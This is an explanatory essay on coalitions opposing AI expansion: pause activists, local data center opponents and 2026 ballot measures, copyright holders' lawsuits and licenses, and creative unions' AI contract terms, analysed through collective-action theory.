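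PauseAI has publicly withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US in a dispute over tactics. Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, favors angry confrontation with people who work at AI companies. A commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* summarized her view that polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, that a confrontation may be the first step in changing someone's mind, and that public callouts bring in donations and recruits. The commenter was unconvinced, because similar moral condemnation didn't seem to have worked well for animal advocates. Both could be right, since confrontation may attract committed recruits and also put off politicians whose support the organizations need.

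Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and gone to jail for it, hoping to use their trials to argue that the danger from AI justified breaking the law. In November 2025 the group cut ties with one of its founders, whom it accused of assaulting another member.

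ControlAI, based in London, relies more on private briefings than on public demonstrations. Its lobbying team of about three people has persuaded over a hundred British parliamentarians to back binding rules for the most powerful AI. Encode began in 2020 as a network of high school students and grew to more than a thousand young volunteers, although it had only three full-time employees in late 2025. It co-sponsored California's AI safety bills, including the transparency law the state passed in 2025. Encode favors restrictions on AI but is not a pause group, because companies could follow the safety rules it supports and still keep training models.

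ControlAI's success with so few people suggests that getting politicians to agree is the easier part. At a PauseAI conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, the Green MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the campaigners but asked them for more public support. Politicians can sign a statement with little risk, but backing a pause would set them against an industry their governments are courting.

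### How many people turn out

Two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. By spring 2025, its largest protest had still drawn fewer than 50. In February 2026, about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies, half of them with Pull the Plug, a new British group. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the march the largest protest up to then held solely about the risks of AI. In San Francisco, about 200 people marched between AI companies' offices that March.

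Activist networks grew again after alarming news in September. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up within days of stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade. In October, activists held a nationwide US protest under the slogan "Freeze AI Now", including a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026). On November 21, PauseAI UK marched to Downing Street. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* put the crowd at nearly 1,000, most of them young, while Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported "hundreds".

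*One year of PauseAI UK* estimates that attendance doubles about every seven months. Growth from 300 to 1,000 in nine months would be faster than that, but if the November crowd was closer to 600, attendance only doubled. The same post describes a hypothetical march of a million people that forces the prime minister to open treaty negotiations. Growing from 1,000 to a million would take ten doublings, or almost six years at seven months each. The organizers hope a disaster short of extinction would bring the crowds sooner.

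Olson's theory predicts this gap between sign-ups and marchers. Signing up takes a minute, while marching takes a Saturday and doesn't noticeably change the marcher's own chance of survival. If 20,000 people joined in September, at most one in twenty of them marched in November. The actual share was probably lower, since some of the marchers had surely joined earlier.

Extinction may also be a poor subject for recruiting. Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran a randomized trial in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index that put environmental harms at 100, job loss scored 58 and human extinction scored 14, the lowest. This doesn't mean that people consider extinction unimportant. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial, and people get angry more readily about harm that is happening now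 to someone they feel responsible for, such as harm from a data center planned near their home.

### What a data center does to its neighbors

A large data center can use as much electricity as a city, and one way it can raise other people's bills is through the cost of new grid equipment. Suppose, as an invented example, that a utility spends $200 million on a power line and substation for one data center. If the state regulator lets the utility recover the money equally from 500,000 customers, each pays $400, plus financing costs, over the life of the equipment. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune (2026), objected that the bill for such improvements goes to "the people, the consumers of the utility," rather than to the developer.

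Data centers can also raise electricity bills through the price of power, which rises when demand grows faster than supply. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of the 2025–26 auction to data centers. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, although businesses pay part of it. But a big new customer can lower everyone's bills by paying part of the grid's fixed costs, so the effect depends largely on local supply and the rates regulators set.

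Many data centers use water because evaporation is a cheap way to remove heat. *Local Opposition Blocks $68 Billion in US AI Data Centers* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google's data centers worldwide used about 7.7 billion gallons in 2024, a good part of it from watersheds already short of water. Closed-loop systems, which reuse their cooling water, need much less. But TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) describes critics who argue that even efficient cooling can strain a local supply when a site is big enough.

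People near a data center also hear its cooling fans day and night, and its diesel backup generators during regular tests. Where the grid can't supply enough power, some companies burn gas on site. In Memphis, residents of mostly Black neighborhoods fought Elon Musk's company xAI over air pollution from the gas turbines it brought in to power its data center.

The buildings also take up land that could have been used for housing. Mills cites a homebuilders' lobbyist who told a Virginia hearing that data centers were outbidding residential developers, and reports that land prices in some Texas markets had risen from $40,000 to $300,000 an acre. Landowners who sell at the higher price benefit, and the town may gain tax revenue and construction jobs, so a community is rarely unanimous about data centers.

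The effect on power bills is diffuse because a whole region shares it, but noise and the loss of a view affect perhaps a few hundred households. Suppose a couple living beside the site fear that their $400,000 house will lose a tenth of its value. They have $40,000 at stake, over 130 times the $300 that a resident would gain from the hypothetical AI law used to explain Olson's theory. A local campaign also costs little because it targets a council or zoning board whose members live nearby and need only a few hundred votes. If a lawyer and yard signs cost $30,000, the couple would come out ahead even if they paid for everything themselves, provided the campaign was very likely to succeed. In practice, they can ask their neighbors to contribute, and the neighbors will notice if someone doesn't help.

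### How much the local groups have stopped

Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* counted at least 142 opposition groups in 24 states, and found that $18 billion of projects had been blocked and $46 billion delayed over about two years. There were 396 groups by the end of 2025, and Fortune reports that there were 833 three months later. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in that quarter.

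The second-quarter figures were lower, at 45 projects worth $68 billion. According to TechSpot, these still made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in the period. The number of groups hardly changed, at 843, but by then they covered every state except Hawaii.

A delayed project may still go ahead, and a developer short of power or money may blame local opposition. Data Center Watch is also owned by a company, 10a Labs, that sells its reports to people worried about such risks. A narrower count from another firm, Relae, includes only cancellations after community pushback. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, with $64 billion of planned investment lost. Local governments formally refused seven of these projects and stopped four more with zoning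 bans, and developers withdrew the other five. So opponents can stop individual projects, even if the larger totals exaggerate their power.

Governments have also begun to act before anyone proposes a project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes moratoriums that give officials time to write rules on land use, water and electricity. New York has a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that technology companies build, and Cleveland also has a temporary halt.

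### The ballot measures of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The table groups the results listed in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved other limits, such as zoning or a required public vote | 5 |
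| Approved an advisory statement against data centers | 2 |
| Rejected an advisory statement in favor of data centers | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning, site approval or terms for a developer | 6 |
| Rejected a limit (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 votes across ten states. The exception was Harwood, where voters turned down a proposed review requirement that also covered other kinds of development. The record is remarkable, even though nine of the 40 results were only advisory and the towns that held votes were presumably ones where people already cared about the subject. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that four Ohio communities, including Defiance and Conneaut, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. This would exclude any site big enough to train a frontier model,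 which takes hundreds of megawatts.

Other measures allow data centers under certain conditions. Issue 28 in Grove City, Ohio, requires a public vote on any development that would cover over 50 acres, use over 20 megawatts of power or use over half a million gallons of water a day, and it sets standards for the effect on the community. In Perry, Ohio, Issue 16 requires hyperscale developers to provide financial guarantees to the community if they want certain tax incentives. The guarantees are meant to keep the town from losing money on any data centers that are built.

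### A pause, or a different site?

None of these measures mentions training or the capabilities of AI models. A developer that loses in Defiance can try another county, state or country. Data Center Watch described the opposition in its early count as "largely motivated by local concerns", such as utility bills, water, noise, property values and green space. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, likewise attributes the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution. Residents with these concerns should be satisfied if the company builds somewhere else or pays its own costs.

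Polls suggest that the objection goes beyond particular sites. In an October 2026 Bowling Green State University poll, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, and most of them can't have been living next to a proposed site. After the November election, some leading Democrats in the House of Representatives called for a national moratorium on new data centers, a demand that moving a project to another state would not satisfy. But the Ohio poll was about construction, so it doesn't show how many opponents would support a pause on AI training. A respondent could want to halt construction because of the electric bill and still use a chatbot every day.

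If data center construction stopped, companies could keep training more capable models on the computers they already have, though with less room to grow. They would still want data centers during a pause on training, to run existing models for their customers, so a town might get the noise anyway. The demands for a halt to construction and for a pause overlap mainly because a shortage of computers would slow AI down. Local opponents are therefore useful to supporters of a pause, at least for now, whether or not those opponents care about extinction.

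Technology companies have tried to buy off the opposition. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates that cover the full cost of powering its data centers, and to return more water to local supplies than it uses. The votes ten months later suggest that such offers hadn't satisfied residents, perhaps because residents don't trust the promises or because the payments don't reduce the noise. More expensive offers may work better, and the companies can afford them.

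Some activists connect the local harms of data centers with AI itself. On December 5, 2026, Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people through London to demand regulation and a halt to the expansion of data centers (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull the Plug complains of misinformation, surveillance, the theft of copyrighted work and damage to the environment, and calls for more democratic control, but doesn't mention extinction or a pause. Pull the Plug marched with PauseAI in February, so the two can cooperate, but a law that addressed Pull the Plug's complaints could leave frontier training unrestricted.

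### Two accounts of how activism lasts

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the American economist Anthony Downs, describes how public interest in a problem rises and falls in a five-stage "issue-attention cycle." In the first stage, only experts and a few interest groups pay attention to the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which becomes confident that the problem can be solved quickly. In the third stage, people realize what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem. Interest falls in the fourth stage as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and others get bored. In the last stage, the issue lingers and occasionally regains attention, while the agencies and programs set up during the excitement continue to operate.

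Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a minority suffers from the problem, when the arrangements causing it benefit a majority or a powerful few, and when the subject stops being exciting. AI risk meets the second condition well. It fits the first less neatly because hardly anyone is suffering from extinction risk yet, but that makes it even easier for people to turn their attention elsewhere. The September sign-ups look like his second stage. The third would come once a pause was in force, when users would notice the better models they weren't getting and investors would count their losses.

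PauseAI UK expects to avoid such a decline. *One year of PauseAI UK* predicts that progress in AI will be the main driver of the movement's growth, because each new model will frighten more people. That could keep the subject exciting for as long as the AI race continues. But if a pause succeeded, frightening new models would stop appearing, and the movement would lose its best means of recruiting.

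The sociologist Verta Taylor explained how a cause can survive without public attention, a condition she called "abeyance". Her *Social Movement Continuity* (1989) examines the American women's movement from 1945 to the mid-1960s, when many people thought it had died. The National Woman's Party, which had led the militant wing of the campaign for women's suffrage, kept going with a few thousand members and a much smaller active core. Most were well-off, older women who had joined in the suffrage era. Some lived together at the party's headquarters in Washington, and close friendships helped members bear decades of unrewarding work.

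The party kept the Equal Rights Amendment before Congress and lobbied for the ban on sex discrimination in employment that became part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. When a mass women's movement revived in the later 1960s, it adopted the amendment as a goal and drew some of its activists from the party. But the close ties among members that kept the party alive also made it hard to join, and it attracted few young, working-class or Black women.

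PauseAI's core resembles the National Woman's Party, as Taylor describes it, more than PauseAI's September recruits do. Its organizers started when almost nobody agreed with them, work for little pay, and hold social events partly to keep volunteers involved for years. The party survived a factional fight in the 1940s, so the PauseAI organizations could survive their split too. Money is a bigger worry, because the party owned a headquarters and had wealthy members. But running PauseAI UK at its recent size for ten years would cost about £1 million, which a single patron could pay.

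This kind of survival would help activists more with winning a pause after a future disaster than with defending one already in force. The National Woman's Party could wait for a more favorable decade, but supporters of an existing pause would have to win votes during years of low public interest, when AI companies were lobbying to end it and most of the September recruits had left.

Downs's account fits the local opponents better, except that his third stage, in which people discover the costs and lose enthusiasm, is less of a threat. A town that refuses a data center gives up only some tax revenue and jobs it never had. Interest lasts about as long as the project does, because the neighbors have won if the developer leaves, and they have little left to stop once the building is running. Data Center Watch sees the growth of opposition in early 2026 as a structural shift rather than a passing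 spike, because communities now copy one another's methods. That is plausible as long as developers keep proposing new sites, but the opposition would then persist by new neighbors replacing the old ones.

The Black environmental organizers in Mahoney's account are an exception. They had been fighting for years before the November votes, and like Taylor's suffrage veterans, they are likely to continue when others lose interest. But they are committed to protecting their communities from pollution and high bills, and a cleaner data center could do that without any pause in training.

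## What copyright holders want from AI companies

Copyright holders already had trade associations and lawyers when AI companies began training models on their books, songs, articles and films, whereas people who live near a proposed data center have to form a group before they can fight it. Copyright holders have since won large payments from some AI companies. But most of them want a share of the money from AI, and those who are paid when companies train on their work have a reason to oppose a halt to training.

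### Why owners organize easily

Three companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, control most of the world's recorded music. Warner, the smallest, took in $7.437 billion in the year to September 2026 (Boles, 2026, *YouTube paid Warner Music about $1bn in fiscal 2026*). Losing 1% of that revenue to AI-generated songs would cost Warner about $74 million a year. The hypothetical campaign in the account of Olson's theory cost $50 million, so Warner could profit from funding such a campaign alone if it was likely to prevent the loss.

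A major record company doesn't have to act alone. In 2024, the record companies' trade association sued the AI music start-ups Suno and Udio on behalf of all three majors. Book publishers, newspapers and music publishers have associations too, and *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists several that filed briefs against OpenAI.

### Copying and competing

Copyright holders' first complaint is that AI companies copied their works to train models without permission or payment. Training involves making copies, so in the United States a company needs a license unless its copying counts as fair use. To decide whether it does, judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the company took and the effect on the market for the original. Copying is more likely to count as fair use if its purpose is new, or "transformative".

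The other complaint is that AI products compete with the works they were trained on. A chatbot may repeat passages from a book, or look up a news article and summarize it so the reader never visits the newspaper's site. More often, a model writes a new song or story that doesn't copy any particular work but still takes customers from copyright holders. Copyright doesn't protect a style or a genre, so owners can rarely sue over such output. They argue instead that this competition, which lawyers call "market dilution", is a form of market harm and should count against the company when a judge decides whether the training was fair use.

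AI companies and copyright holders report very different figures for how often models repeat text. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). An expert for the book authors extracted 437 verbatim passages from 43 of 212 books, while Microsoft found none from 202 titles in the logs of its chatbot Copilot (Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026)). These results can be consistent, since a determined tester can get text out of a model that ordinary users never ask for.

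Microsoft also told the court that print sales of 125 of the books, all from before 2017, declined more slowly after ChatGPT and Copilot appeared. This is weak evidence against dilution. Sales of most books fall fastest soon after publication, so a slower decline later is normal, and competition from AI would probably hurt new books and commissions first.

A pause would do little about either complaint. The companies have already made the copies and could keep selling the models trained on them.

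### The law at the end of 2026

As of November 2026, American courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). The Third Circuit in Philadelphia is the only appeals court to have ruled on AI training, and it decided against ROSS Intelligence on September 29, 2026.

ROSS built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, a database owned by Thomson Reuters. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS, with questions based on Westlaw's "headnotes", short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. ROSS argued that its use was fair because its customers never saw the headnotes. The court answered that ROSS and Westlaw both used the headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law. ROSS could have written its questions from some ten million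 free court opinions, but using headnotes was quicker, and "ease is not a justification for copying". The court found that ROSS had infringed 2,243 headnotes.

ROSS's system did not write text, and the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, which produces new text, images or music. Copyright lawyers still expect other litigants to test the ruling's reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published a commentary by Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The reasoning fits a song generator trained on songs better than it fits a general chatbot, which has many uses that a novel does not. The ruling also binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit, and the largest suits are in New York and California.

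ROSS closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of Thomson Reuters' copyright lawsuit (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). Such a suit can therefore shut down a small AI company, but OpenAI can afford to defend itself against one.

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training and fair use in June 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* emphasizes that each decision depended on the evidence in its own case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that Anthropic had broken the law by building a library of pirated copies. He rejected the dilution argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria took dilution seriously and thought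 that training without permission would often be illegal. Meta still won because the authors who sued offered hardly any evidence of market harm.

Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. It will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). When some authors objected that this was too little, the judge replied that "success at trial was not assured" (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic settles with authors and publishers for $1.5B in landmark copyright case*, 2026). Other authors opted out and are still suing.

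No author would have fought Anthropic in court for $3,000, which many of them have to share with a publisher. The class action solved this collective action problem. A few authors sued on behalf of everyone, and their lawyers worked in the hope of a fee, which Outlook Business puts at over $101 million. The settlement also shows the limits of this kind of pressure. Anthropic had to destroy its pirated files but kept its models, and it paid about a thousandth of its valuation when it listed its shares that November.

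The biggest pending case combines about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those brought by the Authors Guild and *The New York Times* in 2023. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to decide on fair use without a trial. He accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The parties finished their written arguments in the authors' case in November 2026, and the court has yet to schedule a hearing (Authors Guild, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*, 2026).

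News publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The lowest normal award under American law is $750 per work, so if every work qualified the total would be

10.8 million × $750 = $8.1 billion.

A court might count many articles as a single work or find that some don't qualify, which would make the sum much smaller. Still, the possibility of the larger sum gives the publishers a good deal of bargaining power, and owners in a similar position have generally used such power to get licenses.

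### From lawsuits to licenses

Universal Music settled with the AI music company Udio in October 2025, sixteen months after record companies sued it. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform* reports that Universal received compensation and licensed its recordings and songs for a new service. In November, Warner settled with Udio and then with Suno, which investors had just valued at $2.45 billion. The companies haven't published the settlement amounts.

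Suno agreed to retire its original model and build a new one with Warner from licensed music, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to* (2026). The law firm CMS notes that Suno may also train future models on Warner's content. The first models Suno and Warner built together came out in September 2026. As of February, Sony was the only major label that had settled with neither start-up (LatestLY).

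*The New York Times* evidently doesn't object to AI companies training on its articles if they pay. It spent $10.8 million on its AI lawsuits in 2024. In May 2025, while still suing OpenAI, it licensed its articles to Amazon, which may use them to train models and show excerpts in products such as the Alexa voice assistant. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon would pay $20–25 million a year, nearly 1% of the Times's revenue.

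**Film.** The film studios Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025. That December, Disney agreed to let people use more than 200 of its characters in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for three years. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which would have given Disney a stake in the company's growth. The deal fell through in March 2026, when OpenAI decided to close Sora.

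These agreements are side payments, meaning money or concessions that a company gives a group to drop its opposition. Besides money, Warner got Suno to retire its original model, a real restriction on AI that few other groups have matched. But Suno trained newer models to replace it.

### How a license changes the effect of a pause

Suppose, using invented figures, that a large copyright owner earns $100 million a year from AI licenses, with $60 million for training new models and $40 million for the use of its works in existing products. It also loses $150 million a year in sales to AI substitutes. The owner would be $50 million a year better off if AI had never existed, so it might seem a natural supporter of a pause.

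However, the owner would still lose $150 million a year to existing models during a pause. The pause could only prevent further losses to better models, assumed here to be $20 million in the first year, $40 million in the second, and so on. Nobody would pay for new training during the pause.

| Year of the pause | Extra losses prevented | Training fees lost | Effect on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
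| 1 | $20M | $60M | –$40M |
| 2 | $40M | $60M | –$20M |
| 3 | $60M | $60M | $0 |
| 4 | $80M | $60M | +$20M |
| 5 | $100M | $60M | +$40M |
| Total | $300M | $300M | $0 |

The owner would lose $60 million over a three-year pause and break even after five years. An owner with the same sales but no license would gain from the first year and be $300 million ahead after five. Signing the license therefore made the owner likely to oppose a short pause that it would otherwise probably have supported.

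Both owners would get more from other restrictions. A ban on selling the competing models would save the licensed owner $170 million in the first year and cost it $100 million in fees. A law that made AI companies pay for past and future training would bring in money without ending the licenses. It therefore makes sense for owners to spend their lobbying budgets on seeking payment.

The result depends on the split between fees for training and fees for use, which is rarely public. A newspaper whose licensing income came mostly from chatbots quoting its current articles would lose little from a pause. The table's results also hold only if the pause covers the models the owner is worried about. A pause on frontier AI might not apply to a specialized music generator such as Suno's, in which case Warner would keep its licensing income but still face competition from Suno.

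Court rulings could also affect whether copyright holders support a pause in training. If Judge Stein decides that OpenAI needed permission, owners will be able to charge more for training and will have more to lose from a pause. If OpenAI wins, many training fees may disappear and owners will have less reason to want training to continue, so supporters of a pause might find more allies among them.

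### Lobbying in the United States and Britain

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the Trump administration to support their view that training on copyrighted works is fair use. More than 400 people in film, television and music signed a letter urging the administration to refuse. Artists also helped defeat a proposed federal ban on state AI laws that summer. In January 2026, about 800 artists and writers joined a campaign called "Stealing Isn't Innovation", which recommended licensing deals as the better way to develop AI. Copyright holders have also backed bills that would make AI companies disclose which works they trained on, because owners can't demand payment for copying they don't know about.

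The federal government has not adopted the copyright owners' view. Rijo reports that OpenAI has quoted a US government brief in support of its fair use defense. Owners also face well-organized opponents, including technology trade associations, library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

The British dispute began in December 2024, when the government proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Owners replied that they couldn't realistically find and opt out every copy of a work online. In February 2025, more than 1,000 musicians released an album of near-silent recordings made in empty studios to protest the proposal, and national newspapers opposed it on their front pages.

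Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, then proposed an amendment to a data bill that would have made AI companies reveal what they had copied. The Lords voted for versions of it several times in the spring, and the government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove them. The bill became law in June without Kidron's amendment, but it required the government to report on copyright and AI within nine months.

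The government's consultation drew more than 11,500 responses. Of those who used the online form, 88% wanted to require AI companies to get a license in every case, and 3% supported the government's opt-out plan. Respondents weren't a representative sample of the public, and copyright owners had urged their supporters to respond, so the results show how well owners can mobilize. In March 2026, the government said it no longer preferred the opt-out plan or any other option.

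British copyright owners had blocked a change in the law, but they had not gained a new right to payment. They also have trouble enforcing their existing rights. In November 2025, the High Court in London rejected most of the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, another maker of image generators. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain, and the judge held that the model itself was not an infringing copy.

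No major record company, publisher, film studio or news group appears to have endorsed a pause. Some individual artists have, including the musician will.i.am and the actor and writer Stephen Fry, who signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. The large copyright holders may hold back partly because they want to use AI themselves. Warner has a partnership with Stability AI, and Thomson Reuters, which beat ROSS in court, sells AI products to lawyers.

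### Authors and artists without a catalog

A record company or a newspaper group owns thousands of works that it can license together. An illustrator or translator may own only a few works, or none if clients buy the rights, and earns a living mainly from new commissions. A license for old work does little to help someone whose clients have switched to an image generator. Even when a catalog earns money from AI licensing, the artist depends on the owner to pass some of it on. Warner has promised its artists control over whether AI services can use their voices and likenesses, but artists don't negotiate the price of their label's catalog.

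In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. In a University of Cambridge survey of 258 British novelists published in November 2025, 39% said AI had already reduced their income, and about half thought it likely to replace their work entirely. People who have lost work or income are probably more likely to answer such surveys. The losses they describe differ from a record company's because a single commission can be a large part of a year's pay.

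Not all authors want stronger copyright. The Authors Guild is suing OpenAI, while the Authors Alliance, whose members want their work to circulate widely, filed a brief on OpenAI's side. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the ROSS ruling as harmful to fair use. Salaried academics who want readers may gain little from license fees, unlike novelists who live on royalties.

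Individual creators would often gain more from a pause than the companies that own catalogs, because creators have less license income to lose. Suppose better models would cost each translator another $2,000 in commissions next year, and a pause would prevent this. The pause would save 100,000 translators $200 million in total, ten times what the large owner in the table would save in the first year. But no translator could profitably spend more than $2,000 on a campaign, while the large owner has $60 million a year in training fees to protect.

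## Creative-sector unions and their AI contracts

A translator who might lose $2,000 to AI can't profitably campaign against it alone. Hollywood's writers and actors had the same problem, but they already belonged to unions, which have won contract clauses on consent, pay and credit since 2023. Those contracts bind film studios and game publishers, and none requires an AI company to stop training models.

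### How a union gets its members to act

A union's dues make every member help pay for its campaigns. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), for example, collects 1.5% of what its members earn from writing.

Members pay dues because they need work under the union's contract, which sets minimum pay and makes employers contribute to health insurance. These are selective incentives in Olson's sense. According to a WGA contract summary (2026), writers recently qualified for insurance by earning $46,759 a year, although contributions covered the average cost of care only once earnings reached nearly $190,000. The AI clauses work similarly. In *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger*, from America's Work Force Union Podcast, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, warns performers that the clauses protect them only on union productions.

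A strike brings the free-rider problem back, since each member would like to keep earning while the others stay out. But a union can fine or expel members who work during a strike, and colleagues on a picket line see who crosses it. By stopping work together, members can then cost employers far more than they could spend on lobbying.

### The strikes of 2023

The WGA struck on May 2, 2023, after talks failed with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. According to DLA Piper (2023), writers could return to work on September 27, 148 days later. Pay was a large part of the dispute. During the strike, the screenwriter and guild negotiator August (2023) explained in *My history with AI* that the guild also wanted to stop studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts, and to keep members' scripts out of systems that would generate new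 versions of them.

The guild won most of the first demand. Its contract doesn't recognize AI as a writer, and AI-generated text can't count as "literary material", the contract's term for the work that earns writers pay and credit. The WGA's *Know Your Rights* gives an example: a studio can't hand a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay only the fee for a rewrite. Fortune (2023) reported that studios must also tell writers when material they are given came from AI. Studios can't make a writer use AI, though a writer may choose to if the studio agrees.

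The guild got much less on AI training. LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* quotes the line in which the guild "reserves the right to assert" that the contract or other law prohibits training on writers' material. The studios didn't accept that argument.

SAG-AFTRA began a 118-day strike in July 2023. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, the studios had proposed to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and then use the copies for any purpose, including training AI. The studios disputed that description. Under the contract that ended the strike, a studio must get an actor's informed consent, and pay them, to create or use a "digital replica" of them. A producer also needs consent to prompt an AI system with an actor's name and features to generate a recognizable face, according to SAG-AFTRA's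 list of gains (2023).

The right to consent protects a star better than a background actor. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members, says that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica. The union's leaders knew they hadn't won everything. They told the Los Angeles Times (*SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections*, 2023) that they wanted some language in the contract to build on later. Crabtree-Ireland also reassured the industry that the deal "does not block AI" (Taipei Times, 2023).

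### The video game strike

SAG-AFTRA's video game performers went on strike on July 26, 2024, mainly over AI. The union offered separate agreements to any company that would accept its terms. More than 100 games had signed by the time of SAG-AFTRA's *National Executive Director & Chief Negotiator Duncan Crabtree-Ireland Presents A.I. Report*. Those games could hire union actors, while the big publishers in the dispute could not.

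The union suspended the strike in June 2025, after almost eleven months, and about 95% of the members who voted approved the new contract in July. Game companies must now get consent for replicas and disclose how they use them. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, which bars companies from using their replicas to generate new material. Without this clause, a publisher with enough replicas could have kept working through a strike, so AI would have threatened the union's main source of bargaining power as well as its members' jobs.

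### The contracts of 2026

The actors, writers and directors all reached agreements with the studios in spring 2026 without striking. Each agreement runs for four years instead of the usual three, according to the Associated Press' *Hollywood directors reach tentative 4-year deal with studios and streamers* (2026). The table combines the agreements' main AI terms with those that remain from 2023. The actors' terms come from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), and the directors' from the Miami Herald.

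| Use of AI | What the contract forbids | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Digital replica of an actor | Use without the required consent and pay, or during a strike if the actor could refuse to work | Use with consent |
| Dubbing with a replica | Use without consent, in films that start shooting from July 2027 | Use with consent |
| "Synthetics", AI actors who resemble no identifiable person | Use in a human role without notifying the union and bargaining | Use after bargaining, with a risk of damages |
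| AI-written scripts | Using them to reduce a writer's pay or credit | Giving them to writers, with disclosure |
| AI-generated footage | Use without a director's oversight | Use under a director |
| Licensing members' work to train AI | Doing so without notifying the union | Licensing after notice, even if the union objects |

The clause on synthetics followed an outcry over Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" whose creator said in 2025 that an agency might soon sign her. A studio that wants to use such a character must show that it brings "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a digital replica. Bargaining takes about 26 days. If the studio breaks the rules, the union can seek damages greater than the wages a human would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* notes that the contract doesn't define "significant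 additional value". The clause's strength will therefore depend on arbitrators.

Crabtree-Ireland gave two reasons for not banning AI actors. The union couldn't enforce a ban against AI companies outside its contracts, and the studios feared losing business to those companies. Supporters of a pause in AI development face a similar difficulty with developers in other countries. During the talks the union had also floated a "Tilly tax", which would have charged studios for using AI actors and given the union some income from its members' replacements.

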